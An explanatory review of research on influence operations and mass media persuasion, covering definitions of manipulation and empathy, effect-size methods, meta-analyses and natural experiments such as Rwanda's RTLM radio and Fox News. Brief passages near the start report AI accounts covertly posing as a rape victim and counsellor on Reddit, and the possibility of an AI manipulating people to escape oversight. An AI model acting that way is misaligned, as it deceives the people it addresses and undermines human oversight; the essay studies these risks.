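# Influence Operations, Mass Media and AI: The Evidence on Shaping Preferences and Reducing Empathy

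## What influence, preference and empathy mean, and how effects are measured

An influence operation is an organised, usually large-scale effort to change what a population believes, wants or does. A government runs one when it pays staff to pose online as citizens of another country. Under a broad definition, a health ministry also runs one when it broadcasts frequent radio warnings about smoking. In *How Do You Define a Problem Like Influence?*, Wanless and Pamment (2019) reviewed the terms then used in industry, government and the media, found no common vocabulary, and argued for a broad definition.

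Influence operations have long relied on mass media, such as newspapers, radio, film and television, which let one sender reach a very large audience. On social media, the audience also passes messages on, and ranking software largely determines who sees them. Chatbots can hold a different conversation with each person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, describes people using such systems to manipulate others into harmful decisions and to spread extremist views. It also raises the possibility that an AI system outside human control could manipulate people to escape oversight. How worrying these risks are depends partly on how much deliberate influence can change people, if at all, and on whether it changes their beliefs about facts, their preferences or their concern for others.

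Scholars have changed their minds more than once about how much persuasion changes people's views. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a survey of field evidence by two economists, begins with the pessimists of the early twentieth century, who had watched mass advertising grow and wartime propaganda succeed. Walter Lippmann, writing in 1922, saw citizens as largely at the mercy of powerful persuaders. Then Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and their colleagues followed voters through presidential campaigns, in studies published in 1944 and 1954. They found that after months of intensive campaigning most people held their original views more firmly and very few had switched parties. For decades the consensus was that persuasion had "minimal effects". This was partly because voters mostly saw messages from the side they already favoured, which left little room for conversion however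 good the messages were. Later researchers, with better methods for establishing causation, found effects that varied with the audience and the source. People with little prior knowledge tended to change their views more, and newspaper endorsements shifted voters only when a paper departed from its usual party.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion, in the narrow sense, means changing someone's mind by giving reasons or information that the person can inspect and reject. For example, a canvasser persuades by showing a voter the published cost of a policy and letting the voter check it. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) describes how researchers in Zurich covertly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people debate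 their opinions. The accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Readers could weigh the arguments but not the false biographies that gave them much of their force.

Many authors use "persuasion" more loosely. DellaVigna and Gentzkow apply it to any message, informative or not, from a sender with an interest in changing the receiver's behaviour. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) treat manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion and call the honest variety "rational persuasion". They count deception, which means deliberately causing false beliefs, as a type of manipulation. Coercion differs because it forcibly restricts a person's options, and nudging because it changes how the options are presented. These varying definitions make results hard to compare, since an AI system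 described as "persuasive" may be good at arguing in one paper and good at lying in another.

Even when people agree on terms, manipulation is hard to separate from other kinds of influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses an influential view that manipulation is hidden influence, and the objection that people commonly call guilt trips and nagging manipulative even though both are hard to miss. True statements can also be manipulative. Some evidence suggests that more patients choose an operation when a surgeon quotes a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate, though both figures are accurate. Selecting which accurate facts to present can be manipulative too, and this is probably the most important hard case for propaganda, since a broadcaster can give a badly distorted picture of a minority using only accurate crime reports.

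Akbulut and colleagues separately measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics, which they regard as a harm in itself, and whether people's beliefs or behaviour change afterwards. Neither measure can replace the other, because a manipulative attempt can fail, and a successful one may have worked through its honest parts.

### Beliefs, attitudes, preferences and behaviour

A belief is what a person takes to be true, and a preference is what they want or value. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something, usually based on both beliefs and preferences. Behaviour is what the person does. Someone may believe that a refugee programme is expensive, care more about low taxes than about refugees, dislike the programme for both reasons, and vote against it. A campaign that corrected the cost estimate might change the person's vote without changing how much they care about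 refugees.

After a prominent food-poisoning episode, different areas of Los Angeles began requiring restaurants to post hygiene scores. DellaVigna and Gentzkow cite a study by Jin and Leslie, who found that attendance at highly rated restaurants rose substantially and that hospitals saw fewer cases of food poisoning. The natural reading is that diners had wanted clean kitchens all along, and that the scores changed where they ate by changing their beliefs about which kitchens were clean.

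A South African lender randomly varied the content of the loan offers it mailed. Including a picture of an attractive woman raised take-up about as much as cutting the monthly interest rate by two percentage points. The picture conveyed nothing about the loan, so a change in beliefs alone is a poor explanation. But the picture didn't necessarily give anyone a new preference for debt. It may have drawn attention to the letter or briefly changed the recipient's mood, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow concede that such possibilities make it harder to distinguish belief-based from preference-based accounts.

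Behaviour can also change without a change in belief or preference. In a door-to-door charity campaign, researchers left a notice on some households' doors the day before a collector visited. When the notice included a "do not disturb" box to tick, giving fell by 30%. Apparently, some of the people who gave to unannounced collectors would have preferred not to be asked.

One way to tell the mechanisms apart is to look at people who already know the subject, since new information should affect them less. Among households that had never bought a new yogurt, one extra television advertisement a week had the same effect as a ten-cent price cut. Among households that had tried it, the effect was a fifth of that size and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This pattern fits the view that advertising works by informing people.

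The distinction between changing beliefs and changing preferences matters for judging harm. DellaVigna and Gentzkow point out that if people are rational and a message affects only their beliefs, receiving it cannot leave them worse off on average. If a message changes what people want, it is unclear whether to judge the result by their old preferences or their new ones. There is also the least evidence about changes in preferences. Linch notes that until mid-2026, studies of AI persuasion typically recorded stated beliefs, and rarely behaviour or long-run preferences.

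### Empathy, concern and hostility

"Empathy" covers several abilities and motives that can occur separately. Suppose someone is watching footage of a child hurt in a bombing. Affective empathy is sharing the child's distress while knowing that it began with the child. Theory of mind, the ability to infer what others think and feel, lets the viewer work out that the child is afraid of the rescuers, whether or not the viewer feels anything about it. Empathic concern, also called compassion, is caring about the child's welfare and wanting it to improve. Prosocial motivation is willingness to help even when it means giving something up, such as money.

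*A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* (Singer, 2025) reviews evidence that sharing others' feelings, inferring their mental states and feeling compassion for them are distinct. People who share others' feelings strongly are not necessarily good at inferring mental states, and people with psychopathy can infer them normally but share feelings less. Sharing can also become so intense that people experience another's suffering as their own burden and often withdraw. When researchers trained volunteers in empathy and then in compassion, the empathy training made distressing videos feel worse, while the compassion training returned negative feelings to their starting level and increased positive ones.

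Helping seems to depend more on concern for others than on sharing their feelings. *Cyberbullying Among Adolescent Bystanders* cites earlier research in which concern predicted helpful action, while shared feeling either did not predict helping or predicted less of it. *(State) empathy* also describes compassion as the proposed link between empathy and helping. If so, propaganda that eroded people's concern could reduce their willingness to help much more than propaganda that only dulled their distress at suffering, which might have little effect. A study that reports a fall in "empathy" without specifying which component fell does not show which of these effects to expect.

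Hostility to a group, meaning active dislike or a wish to see it do badly, is different from a lack of empathy for it. A person can be indifferent to the suffering of a distant people and bear them no ill will, or detest a rival party and still be upset when one of its members is injured. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* (Everett, Faber and Crockett, 2015) describes an economic game that separates favouring one's own side from attacking the other. Players in two groups can put money into either of two pools. Both pools pay every member of the player's own group, but one also takes money from every member of the other group. Choosing the harmless pool shows attachment to one's own side, and choosing the harmful one shows a wish to hurt the opponents or at least to get ahead of them.

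Strong concern for others can accompany more hostility. In *Empathic Concern and Perspective-Taking Have Opposite Effects on Affective Polarization*, Gillissen, Rooduijn and Schumacher (2024) surveyed 1,258 Dutch voters, repeating an American study. Voters with more empathic concern favoured their preferred party more strongly and disliked opposing parties more. Those who more readily took others' perspectives showed less of this bias. These correlations don't establish that concern causes dislike. Plausibly, people direct their concern mainly at their own side and grow angry at whoever seems to threaten it. *Minding the Gap* calls this uneven distribution "parochial empathy", and argues that relations between groups depend more on the gap between empathy for insiders and outsiders than on a person's overall level of empathy.

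Hostility and lack of concern can still be related. *The negative impact of xenophobia on compassion with suffering out-group members* links xenophobia to lower compassion for outsiders in pain, though the link is weaker among people with high general empathy. Hostility and lack of concern still need separate measures. So does dehumanisation, which means regarding or describing people as less than fully human, and psychologists have specific scales for it.

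Beliefs also affect cooperation. Someone may refuse to cooperate with an outsider because they care little for the outsider or because they expect to be cheated. Everett and colleagues recommend the dictator game to rule out the second explanation. In this game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the division, so the first player has nothing to fear or hope for from the second. Propaganda that portrays a minority as dishonest could therefore reduce cooperation with its members without changing how much people give them in the dictator game.

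### How researchers express the size of an effect

The simplest measure is a difference in percentage points. If support for a policy is 50% in one group and 52% in another, the difference is two percentage points. (It is also a rise of 4%, and headlines sometimes prefer the larger number.)

Attitude scales have no natural unit, so researchers often divide the change by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary. Suppose people rate a minority from 0 to 100 and the SD is 20. A broadcast that lowers the average rating by two points has an effect of 0.1 SD, enough to move someone from the middle of a bell-shaped distribution to about the 46th percentile. Using SDs lets researchers compare results from different scales, but the same two-point shift counts as a smaller effect in a country where opinions vary more.

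An intention-to-treat effect is the average effect on everyone assigned to a message, whether or not it reached them. In an experiment on more than 1.5 million Yahoo users, which DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe, Lewis and Reiley assigned some users to see a retailer's advertisements, but only 64% of that group saw any. Average purchases in the whole assigned group were 3% higher than in the comparison group, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. The average includes people who saw nothing because random assignment makes the full groups comparable. Those who saw the advertisements had visited particular websites and may have differed from the rest in other ways.

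A laboratory result can't be applied directly to a population, because experimenters can pay people to sit through a message they might otherwise skip. If the message moves 8% of those who hear it, but only one in twenty people outside the laboratory listens, it moves 0.4% of the population.

The persuasion rate tries to recover the effect on those who were reached and still open to conversion. It takes the difference in outcome, divides it by the difference in exposure, and divides again by the share of people not already convinced:

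persuasion rate = (y₁ − y₀) ÷ (e₁ − e₀) ÷ (1 − c)

Here y₁ and y₀ are the shares who take the action in the more-exposed and less-exposed groups, e₁ and e₀ are the shares of those groups that the message reached, and c is the share who would have acted without any message. Despite its name, the rate includes everyone the message leads to act, whether by argument or by trickery.

Suppose a television channel campaigns for a yes vote in a referendum. In towns that carry it, 40% of residents watch and 52% vote yes. In otherwise similar towns, 10% watch by satellite and 50% vote yes. Dividing the difference in the yes vote (0.02) by the difference in exposure (0.30) gives about 0.067. Dividing that by the share of the population not already convinced, here 0.5, gives about 0.133. The channel therefore convinced about 13% of the unconvinced people it reached, although the yes vote differed by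 only two points.

The adjustment can be large. DellaVigna and Gentzkow imagine a mailing that raises turnout by one percentage point. If it reached only a tenth of voters, and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 50%. This means the mailing persuaded half of the small group who received it and would not otherwise have voted, not half of the electorate.

The calculation also rests on assumptions, chiefly that exposure is effectively random and that the rate is the same for everyone. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that the usual formula generally fails to recover the true causal rate and often overstates it. This can happen when a message attracts an audience with a larger share of unconvinced people than the population has. Suppose 30% of residents start watching the channel when it arrives, and 80% of these new viewers are unconvinced, compared with 50% of the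 whole population. If the channel converts 10% of the unconvinced new viewers, the vote moves by 2.4 points, and the formula gives a rate of 16% instead of the true 10%.

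## Reviews that pool studies of influence operations

A persuasion rate describes one message and one audience. To assess the evidence on influence operations more broadly, Laura Courchesne, Jacob Shapiro and Isra Thange gathered 82 empirical studies, published between 1995 and 2020, for a Princeton research project on conflict. They began with 16 articles from a keyword search, then checked the works those articles cited and the later works that cited them. *Measuring the Effects of Influence Operations* (Bateman, Hickok and colleagues, including the three reviewers, 2021) summarises the results. Each study had to examine a specific population targeted by an influence operation, compare the beliefs or behaviour of exposed and unexposed people, and meet minimum standards of statistical credibility. The paper doesn't specify those standards, which matter because many of the studies were observational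 and relied on statistical adjustments to make the exposed and unexposed groups comparable.

Bateman and colleagues conclude that certain kinds of influence operation can have measurable effects. Their strongest findings concern four to thirty years of exposure to newspapers, radio or television, and a few days of exposure to social media. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) quotes their full review, in which they claim "strong evidence" that long mass-media campaigns affect beliefs, voting and soldiers' risk-taking in combat. For social media, they claim only "some evidence" that exceptionally influential people and organisations can stoke low-level violence.

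The pooled studies don't match current concerns well. Only 21 of the 82 studies looked at social media, and 14 of those looked only at Facebook or Twitter. None of the studies measured effects over weeks or months, the length of an election campaign. Just one tested whether a foreign government had swayed voters through social media, and it found no effect on the beliefs of American Twitter users. The pool also includes research on Fox News, which counts as an influence operation only under a broad definition.

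### What a count of studies can show

One researcher later recoded all 82 articles by effect size and found small effects in 41%, medium in 16%, large in 5% and none in 6%, with the rest falling between categories. All five articles that found no effect studied real-world settings. The labels involved a good deal of judgement, since the articles reported their results in very different units. For example, it is hard to say whether a 15% rise in Rwandans' willingness to mix across ethnic lines is bigger than a gain of 2.6 percentage points for a Croatian nationalist party.

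About 44% of the articles were natural experiments, which use chance differences in exposure that no researcher arranged. These can measure the effects of real propaganda on real populations, but researchers can't repeat an event such as a wartime radio broadcast to check the result. Only 24% of the articles examined how influence works, and only 7% dealt with campaigns meant to do good. The last figure is low partly because of where the reviewers looked, since health and environmental campaigns have large literatures of their own.

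Backfire, where a message pushes people the opposite way, appeared in three articles, each time in a subgroup. American conservatives reacted against liberal views on Twitter, Taiwanese who already distrusted China reacted against pro-Beijing media, and some Austrians reacted against anti-Muslim claims they disagreed with.

The recoding supports the claim that most published studies found an effect in the intended direction. Neither the recoding nor the original review gives the average effect of an influence operation. A count gives a study of 200 people the same weight as a study of 200,000. It also depends on which studies were published, and journals may prefer positive results (publication bias).

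Suppose 20 teams each test the same radio message on 100 listeners and 100 non-listeners, and the message's true effect is to shift opinion by 0.1 SD. In trials this small, a difference must reach about 0.28 SD to be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large. Two teams get 0.30 and 0.38 SD, and the other 18 results average 0.07 SD. If journals publish only the two significant trials, a reviewer will find that every published study shows an effect and that the average is 0.34 SD, more than three times the true effect. If journals publish all 20, the average is about 0.1 SD, which is correct, but a reviewer who only counts significant results will report that 18 of the 20 trials found no significant effect.

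So counting can mislead in either direction, and selective publication inflates both the count and the average. Nobody knows how many unpublished studies are missing from the 82. Finding studies by following citations may have made the problem worse, if striking results are cited more often than dull ones.

### Estimates of the average effect

A meta-analysis combines the estimates from many studies into an average, giving more weight to the more precise ones. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, a meta-analysis by Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), pools 77 randomised experiments on films, television series, radio dramas and podcasts. The experiments had 24,380 participants in 12 countries, though the literature search ended in 2020. Some of the stories were made to persuade, for example to encourage vaccination or reduce prejudice, and others only to entertain.

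In the 63 experiments that compared a story with no message or an unrelated one, the average effect was 0.24 SD in the direction of the message, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. The table shows the effect for each outcome, with an interval of values reasonably compatible with the data. If the interval includes zero, the effect could be due to chance.

| Outcome | Average effect (SD) | 95% interval |
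|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.32 | 0.08 to 0.55 |
| Intentions | 0.30 | 0.11 to 0.48 |
| Attitudes | 0.28 | 0.15 to 0.40 |
| Behaviour | 0.21 | 0.01 to 0.41 |
| Priorities (how much an issue matters to people) | 0.16 | −0.13 to 0.46 |
| Perceived norms (what people think others do or approve of) | 0.06 | −0.19 to 0.30 |

A study's setting probably matters more than the outcome it measured for predicting the effects of a real campaign. The average effect was 0.32 SD in laboratory experiments and 0.11 SD in field experiments, where the interval included zero. One likely reason for the smaller effect is that people outside a laboratory can ignore the message.

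Effects measured after more than a day were only a little smaller than immediate ones (0.20 SD against 0.27). But those figures come from different studies, and the effect shrank in almost all the studies that followed the same people over time. Stories made to persuade had nearly the same effect as stories made to entertain, although researchers tended to test the two kinds on different topics and in different settings.

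Rahmani and colleagues also looked for publication bias. If journals reject small studies unless their results are striking, small published studies should show larger effects than big ones. They found essentially no such pattern. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because field trials that assign whole villages to a programme often give imprecise estimates as well as smaller effects, which could hide inflated effects in small laboratory studies.

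It is unclear how far these results apply to hostile propaganda. Many of the stories encouraged tolerance or healthier habits. The effects on prejudice were, if anything, larger than those on other outcomes, but this doesn't show that a drama could increase prejudice as easily as reduce it.

The evidence on false claims is more direct. Schmid and Bauer (2025), in *Impact of Exposure to Health Misinformation on Belief in Health Misinformation*, pooled 14 studies with about 18,000 participants and found that exposure raised belief in the misinformation by 0.24 SD. Longer pieces raised belief by 0.41 SD, while short statements raised it by 0.06 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero. If that difference is real, many brief false posts may change a reader's beliefs less than one long, plausible article.

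State propaganda seems to persuade people too. *Authoritarian Propaganda is Effective Across Political Contexts and Audiences* (2026), a reanalysis of earlier experiments, reports that such propaganda makes people rate a regime's performance more highly and shifts their views on policy. The effects were similar across a wide range of audiences.

### Whether media change beliefs, norms or behaviour

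*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) describes the effect of information on behaviour as the most significant remaining debate in the field. Silva, Bothen and colleagues argue for one position in *Mass Media, Behaviour Change & Peacebuilding*, a review from the Behavioural Insights Team: that media can change what people do without changing their convictions. They conclude that media change behaviour mainly through perceived norms rather than attitudes.

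Their clearest example is a set of Ugandan videos about domestic violence. Viewers became more willing to report violence, and women experienced less of it over the next six months. The videos had no discernible effect on whether viewers thought such violence was acceptable, but viewers came to expect that neighbours would step in after a report and that the person reporting would not suffer socially.

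A policy brief from XCEPT, a research programme on conflict, goes further, arguing that mass media alone rarely if ever change foundational beliefs or values, but can change behaviour through norms and prompt people who already agree to act. On this view, Islamic State propaganda turns passive supporters into active ones, and drawing someone out of the group requires conversation with a person they trust, who can also offer them another group to belong to.

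The pooled experiments suggest the opposite. Rahmani and colleagues found that beliefs and attitudes changed at least as much as behaviour, and they found no convincing effect on norms. Only eight studies measured norms, though, and the interval is wide enough to include a moderate effect. The two sides also mean different things by "belief". A film that can easily correct a student's idea of how a disease spreads might not change a militant's faith. Even if norms and behaviour both changed, that would not show that media affect behaviour through norms, because the change in norms might not have caused the change in behaviour.

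The general claim that media influence people through norms instead of attitudes therefore looks too strong. The narrower claim, that deep commitments resist mass media, is plausible, but few studies have tested it directly. None of the six outcomes in the table is quite a preference. Priorities come closest, but only four studies measured them.

### Media for and against extremism

Research on extremism covers harsher messages, but much of it still measures mild outcomes. *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?* (Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd, 2022) reviewed 4 experimental and 49 observational studies. In the experiments, a single exposure to media that might radicalise people raised support for political violence by an average of 0.08 SD, which could be due to chance. The effect was slightly larger, at 0.13 SD, for people with aggressive personalities.

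The observational studies show stronger links. Exposure to radical content online had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 with both radical attitudes and involvement in violence, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Watching television in general had a correlation of about zero. But people who already hold radical views look for radical content, and most of these studies can't show whether the views or the exposure came first. Wolfowicz and colleagues judge the evidence to be low quality. The experiments can test cause and effect, but a single viewing in a laboratory is weak evidence about the effect of months spent in an extremist forum.

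Counter-narratives are messages designed to undermine an extremist story, for example by showing members of a hated group behaving admirably. *Counter‐narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation* (Carthy, Doody and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 19 studies of them. In 11 randomised trials, counter-narratives reduced risk factors such as hostility to outsiders by an average of 0.38 SD. Seven studies that compared the same people before and after, without a control group, found almost no change (0.05 SD). The randomised trials deserve more weight, but the two sets of studies also used different messages, which may explain part of the gap.

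Counter-narratives lowered people's sense that an opposing group was physically dangerous, but did not reliably lower their sense that the group's values were alien. The little evidence on intent to act violently was discouraging. Most participants were university or school students, few of whom were likely to become terrorists. The figures of 0.38 for counter-narratives and 0.08 for extremist propaganda do not show that counter-narratives are stronger, because the first mostly measures dislike and fear of a group and the second measures support for violence.

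### Psychological operations in war

Although armies have long tried to influence people, a review of military psychological operations found only a handful of studies that measured effects. The effects were generally small but could be larger in particular circumstances. The reviewers suggest that people tend to reject information that conflicts with their existing beliefs, and that messages work better when the audience identifies strongly with its own group and feels threatened by another.

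In older work covered by the same review, short-term efforts, such as spreading rumours at the front, had a somewhat better record than long strategic campaigns. This seems to conflict with the Princeton finding that the best evidence concerns years of exposure. The difference may be because armies often address enemy populations that have good reason to distrust them, while a domestic broadcaster can build up a willing audience over years.

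Arturo Munoz assessed American psychological operations in Afghanistan from 2001 to 2010 and concluded that some met their objectives, some failed and some were counterproductive. They did not achieve their overall aim of winning most people in contested areas decisively over to the government's side. Taliban propaganda also fell short of its aims, and opinion surveys suggested that Afghans viewed both the Taliban and the NATO forces negatively. Munoz doubted that anyone could usually prove cause and effect in such cases, because leaflets and broadcasts arrive alongside troops, money and political deals.

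Secrecy distorts this record in ways that are hard to correct. Governments classify much of the relevant material, and the people who run operations have little reason to publish an evaluation that might show failure. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* notes that intelligence agencies have also exaggerated the impact of their own operations for bureaucratic advantage. But an operation that worked without anyone noticing would also be missing from the literature.

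## Natural experiments with radio, film, television and social media

Munoz's doubt about proving cause and effect in Afghanistan applies to most propaganda, because the people who spread it usually choose where it goes. A researcher can avoid this problem if something unrelated to politics determines who hears a message. In Rwanda in 1994, whether people could receive radio broadcasts depended largely on the hills around them.

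In April 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority took over the government and began a genocide in which militias, soldiers and ordinary civilians killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. The year before, Hutu hardliners had founded Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a popular station that called for the extermination of the Tutsi and presented killing them as self-defence. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimated how much of the violence the station caused.

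### Comparing villages on either side of a hill

RTLM had a strong transmitter on a mountain in the north-west and a weak one in the capital, Kigali. Yanagizawa-Drott entered their positions and power into radio-engineering software, added a digital map of the terrain, and predicted whether an ordinary radio would pick up the station in each 90-metre square of the country. A village's coverage is the share of its area with a usable signal. Coverage averaged only 19%, according to *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (Danning, 2018), a critique that reanalyses the same data.

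Villages with good and bad reception differed in other ways that could affect the killing, so comparing them directly would be misleading. The main transmitter stood in a region where the extremists had their political base and relatively few Tutsi lived. Tutsi-led rebels advanced from the north and stopped the killing there sooner. Yanagizawa-Drott therefore compared villages only with others in the same commune, the next administrative unit up, and adjusted for distance from the transmitter, altitude and ruggedness. Most of the remaining variation in coverage comes from whether a hill happens to stand between a village and the transmitter.

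The outcome was the number of people from each village's records whom local courts later prosecuted for genocide crimes, about 510,000 nationally. In simplified form, the equation is:

log(people prosecuted) = β × coverage + adjustments + a constant for each commune

The estimate of β was about 0.5, which implies about 22% more participants in a village where 40% has a signal than in a neighbouring village that a hill cuts off from the station completely. For a more typical difference in coverage (one standard deviation, or 23 percentage points), participation was 12–13% higher.

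The method depends on the hills being unrelated to anything else that affected the killing. Yanagizawa-Drott checked whether coverage within communes was related to population, population density, or distance from towns, roads and the border, and found no significant relationship. But the census recorded ethnicity, literacy and wealth only by commune, so nobody could check whether villages with better reception also had more Tutsi residents, for example.

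There is good evidence that RTLM's content mattered, not just access to radio. The government station, Radio Rwanda, was much less extreme, and its signal coverage had no significant relationship with prosecutions. Including it in the analysis also didn't change the estimate for RTLM much. These results don't identify which part of RTLM's content mattered.

### Television and votes

The same reasoning works for television if places get a channel by chance. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) studied the arrival of Fox News, a conservative American news channel launched in October 1996. Cable companies agreed to carry it at different times, so by November 2000 about a fifth of the 9,256 towns in the sample had it, often while neighbouring towns did not. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns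 that got Fox News than in towns that didn't.

In elections before Fox News existed, the towns that later got the channel had not been moving towards the Republicans any faster than other towns. This makes it less likely that Fox went to places that were already becoming more conservative. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate the national effect at about 200,000 votes, a small share of the total but probably enough to decide the very close 2000 election.

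Estimates of Fox News's persuasion rate depend heavily on what counts as watching. In one set of comparisons, Fox's arrival raised the Republican vote share by 0.42 points and the share of people who recalled watching it in the past week by an estimated 12.7 points. Dividing the first figure by the second, with a small adjustment for turnout and for people who already voted Republican, gives a persuasion rate of 3.4%. But the share of people who recorded at least one full half-hour of Fox in a week-long diary rose by only 3.7 points, which gives a rate of 11.6%. Comparisons within counties give rates of 8% using recall and 28% using the diary.

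The range of 3% to 28% therefore comes partly from uncertainty about the audience. If ten minutes of Fox could change someone's vote, the diary measure would leave out some of the people Fox persuaded and make the rate too high. If only regular viewers changed their votes, the recall measure would make the rate too low.

In *Bias in Cable News*, Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) found that nearly 40% of the places recorded in the original data as lacking Fox in 2000 actually had it. With better records, the estimated effect fell to between 0.26 and 0.36 points. The drop is somewhat surprising, because random errors of this kind usually make an effect look smaller, so the errors may not have been random.

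They also used another source of chance variation, the channel's number. People watch a channel more when it is at position 25 than at position 65, and cable companies often gave new channels whatever position was free. Where Fox's position was one standard deviation lower, people watched it for about 2.5 more minutes a week. Each additional 2.5 minutes a week raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 percentage points among those whose viewing responded to the position. The 2.5 minutes is an average that includes many people who watched no Fox at all. A few people probably watched a good deal more, which makes the effect less implausible than it sounds for so little television.

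Satellite viewing provided a check on whether cable companies had given Fox better channel positions in towns that liked it. If they had, satellite subscribers in those towns would probably have watched more Fox too, even though their channel order was the same everywhere. But Fox's position on the local cable system did not predict how much satellite subscribers watched Fox.

Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model of viewing and voting to estimate what would have happened if cable systems had not carried Fox. The table also gives their persuasion rates for Fox and for MSNBC, a rival channel that became openly liberal around 2006. Here the persuasion rate is the share of viewers supporting the other party at the start of an election cycle who had switched to the channel's favoured party by the end.

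| Election | Republican vote share due to Fox (points) | Persuasion rate, Fox | Persuasion rate, MSNBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.46 | 58% | 16% |
| 2004 | 3.59 | 27% | 0% |
| 2008 | 6.34 | 28% | 8% |

The estimate for 2000 is close to the one from Fox's arrival in different towns. The later estimates are much larger because, in the model, Fox's audience roughly doubles, its content moves to the right and its influence builds up from year to year. They also rest on more assumptions, including that viewers always move towards the views of a channel they watch and are never repelled by it. The six-point estimate for 2008 should therefore carry less weight than the direct comparisons.

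Television had a much larger effect in Russia's 1999 parliamentary election. Only one national channel was independent of the government, and about three-quarters of the population could receive it. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compared areas with and without access to the channel. It found that the channel reduced the vote for the government's party by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote for the major opposition parties by 6.3 points and lowered turnout by 3.8 points.

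Competition is one likely reason for the difference from Fox. The Russian channel was the only national alternative to government-controlled television, while American viewers had several other news channels. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that within the United States, Fox had less effect in towns with more cable channels. If this explanation is right, a broadcaster has the most influence where people have few other sources of news, a situation authoritarian governments try to create.

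These vote shifts don't necessarily mean that people changed their minds about whom to support. A channel can also get its sympathisers to vote, or discourage its opponents from voting. Fox raised turnout, especially in Democratic-leaning districts, and DellaVigna and Kaplan attribute part of its effect to conservatives there who would otherwise have stayed at home. In a later chapter, *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, they calculate separate rates for converting Democratic voters and for mobilising non-voters. In Russia, where turnout fell, some government supporters may have lost enthusiasm without choosing another party.

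### Changed wants or changed information

Even a voter who switched parties may have changed only their beliefs about the candidates, and voting records alone can't show whether their preferences changed too.

DellaVigna and Kaplan considered two accounts of why Fox changed votes. In the first, viewers were unsure how biased the channel was, so they reasonably took some of its praise for George W. Bush as evidence that he was a good candidate. In the second, they failed to discount the bias enough. Under the first account, the effect should have faded as viewers learned about the bias. It did not shrink between 2000 and 2004, which fits the second account better, but Fox's audience was growing at the same time, which could have hidden some fading. Both accounts involve a change in what viewers believe about the candidates, and neither requires a change in what they want.

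Fox also raised the Republican vote in Senate races by about 0.7 points, although it gave most of those candidates little direct coverage. DellaVigna and Kaplan interpret this as a general shift in ideology. This is the closest the Fox evidence comes to showing a change in preferences, since viewers could not have been reacting only to information about particular candidates. But they may still have learned something, true or false, about the two parties. Or Fox may have covered national security so much that viewers gave it more weight when they voted, without changing their views on it.

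Martin and Yurukoglu's model represents each person's politics as a single number on a left-right scale. Watching an hour of a channel each week for a year moves that number about 5% of the way towards the channel's position. The number combines beliefs, preferences and party loyalty, so the model can't show which of them changed.

Martin and Yurukoglu's simulation of ten years of viewing shows how small changes could build up. People prefer news that matches their views, the news moves their views further in the same direction, and they then like the channel more. In the simulation, this loop split the population into two groups and raised a standard measure of polarisation by about 2.5%. Without the taste for like-minded news, people watched channels from both sides and the split didn't appear. Surveys of the American public recorded a comparable rise over a decade, though they were too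 imprecise to rule out no rise at all. Polarisation in Congress grew more than ten times as fast.

Entertainment is a more promising place to look for changes in preferences, because it usually makes no argument and gives little political information. Danning describes work by Durante and colleagues on Silvio Berlusconi's commercial television network in Italy. Areas that received the network earlier went on to give more votes to Berlusconi's party, and support was higher in the age groups that watched the most television. Viewers might have come to want different things from politics, but they might also have become fond of Berlusconi or less interested in other sources of information.

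Entertainment also takes up time that people would have spent on something else. Olken used differences in reception caused by Indonesia's mountains, much as Yanagizawa-Drott used Rwanda's hills, and linked better television and radio reception to lower participation in village life and lower trust. If people stay in to watch television, they may see less of their neighbours whatever is on. A comparison of places with and without a signal would include this effect of the broadcasts, even though their message didn't cause it.

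### Persuasion and coordination in Rwanda

The results from Rwanda raise the same problem in a more serious form. RTLM could have increased the killing through persuasion in the loose sense, by making listeners hate the Tutsi more or by convincing them of false claims about a Tutsi plot. Much of this was manipulation in the stricter sense. RTLM could also have increased the killing through coordination, by helping people who already hated the Tutsi to act together.

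Yanagizawa-Drott (2012), in an earlier version of *Propaganda and Conflict*, set out a formal model in which media can increase violence by leading people to expect that others will take part, in addition to any effect of their content on individual listeners. Suppose that 50 men in a village are willing to attack their neighbours, but each will go only if he expects at least 30 others to join him. None knows what the others are thinking, so nobody goes. Then a popular station calls for an attack. Each man hears it, knows that the others have heard it too, and expects them to turn up. All 50 go, although none hates the victims any more than before.

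Several findings fit the coordination account. Yanagizawa-Drott counted people prosecuted for organised violence, mostly militia members, separately from those prosecuted for violence outside such groups. Militia violence hardly rose with coverage until a large part of the village could hear RTLM, then rose sharply. It was also higher in villages whose neighbours within 10 kilometres had good reception, after adjusting for the village's own coverage. Violence by other civilians showed no such spillover. But the estimates of the sharp rise are imprecise, and the spillover could also come from listeners repeating RTLM's claims to people in nearby villages.

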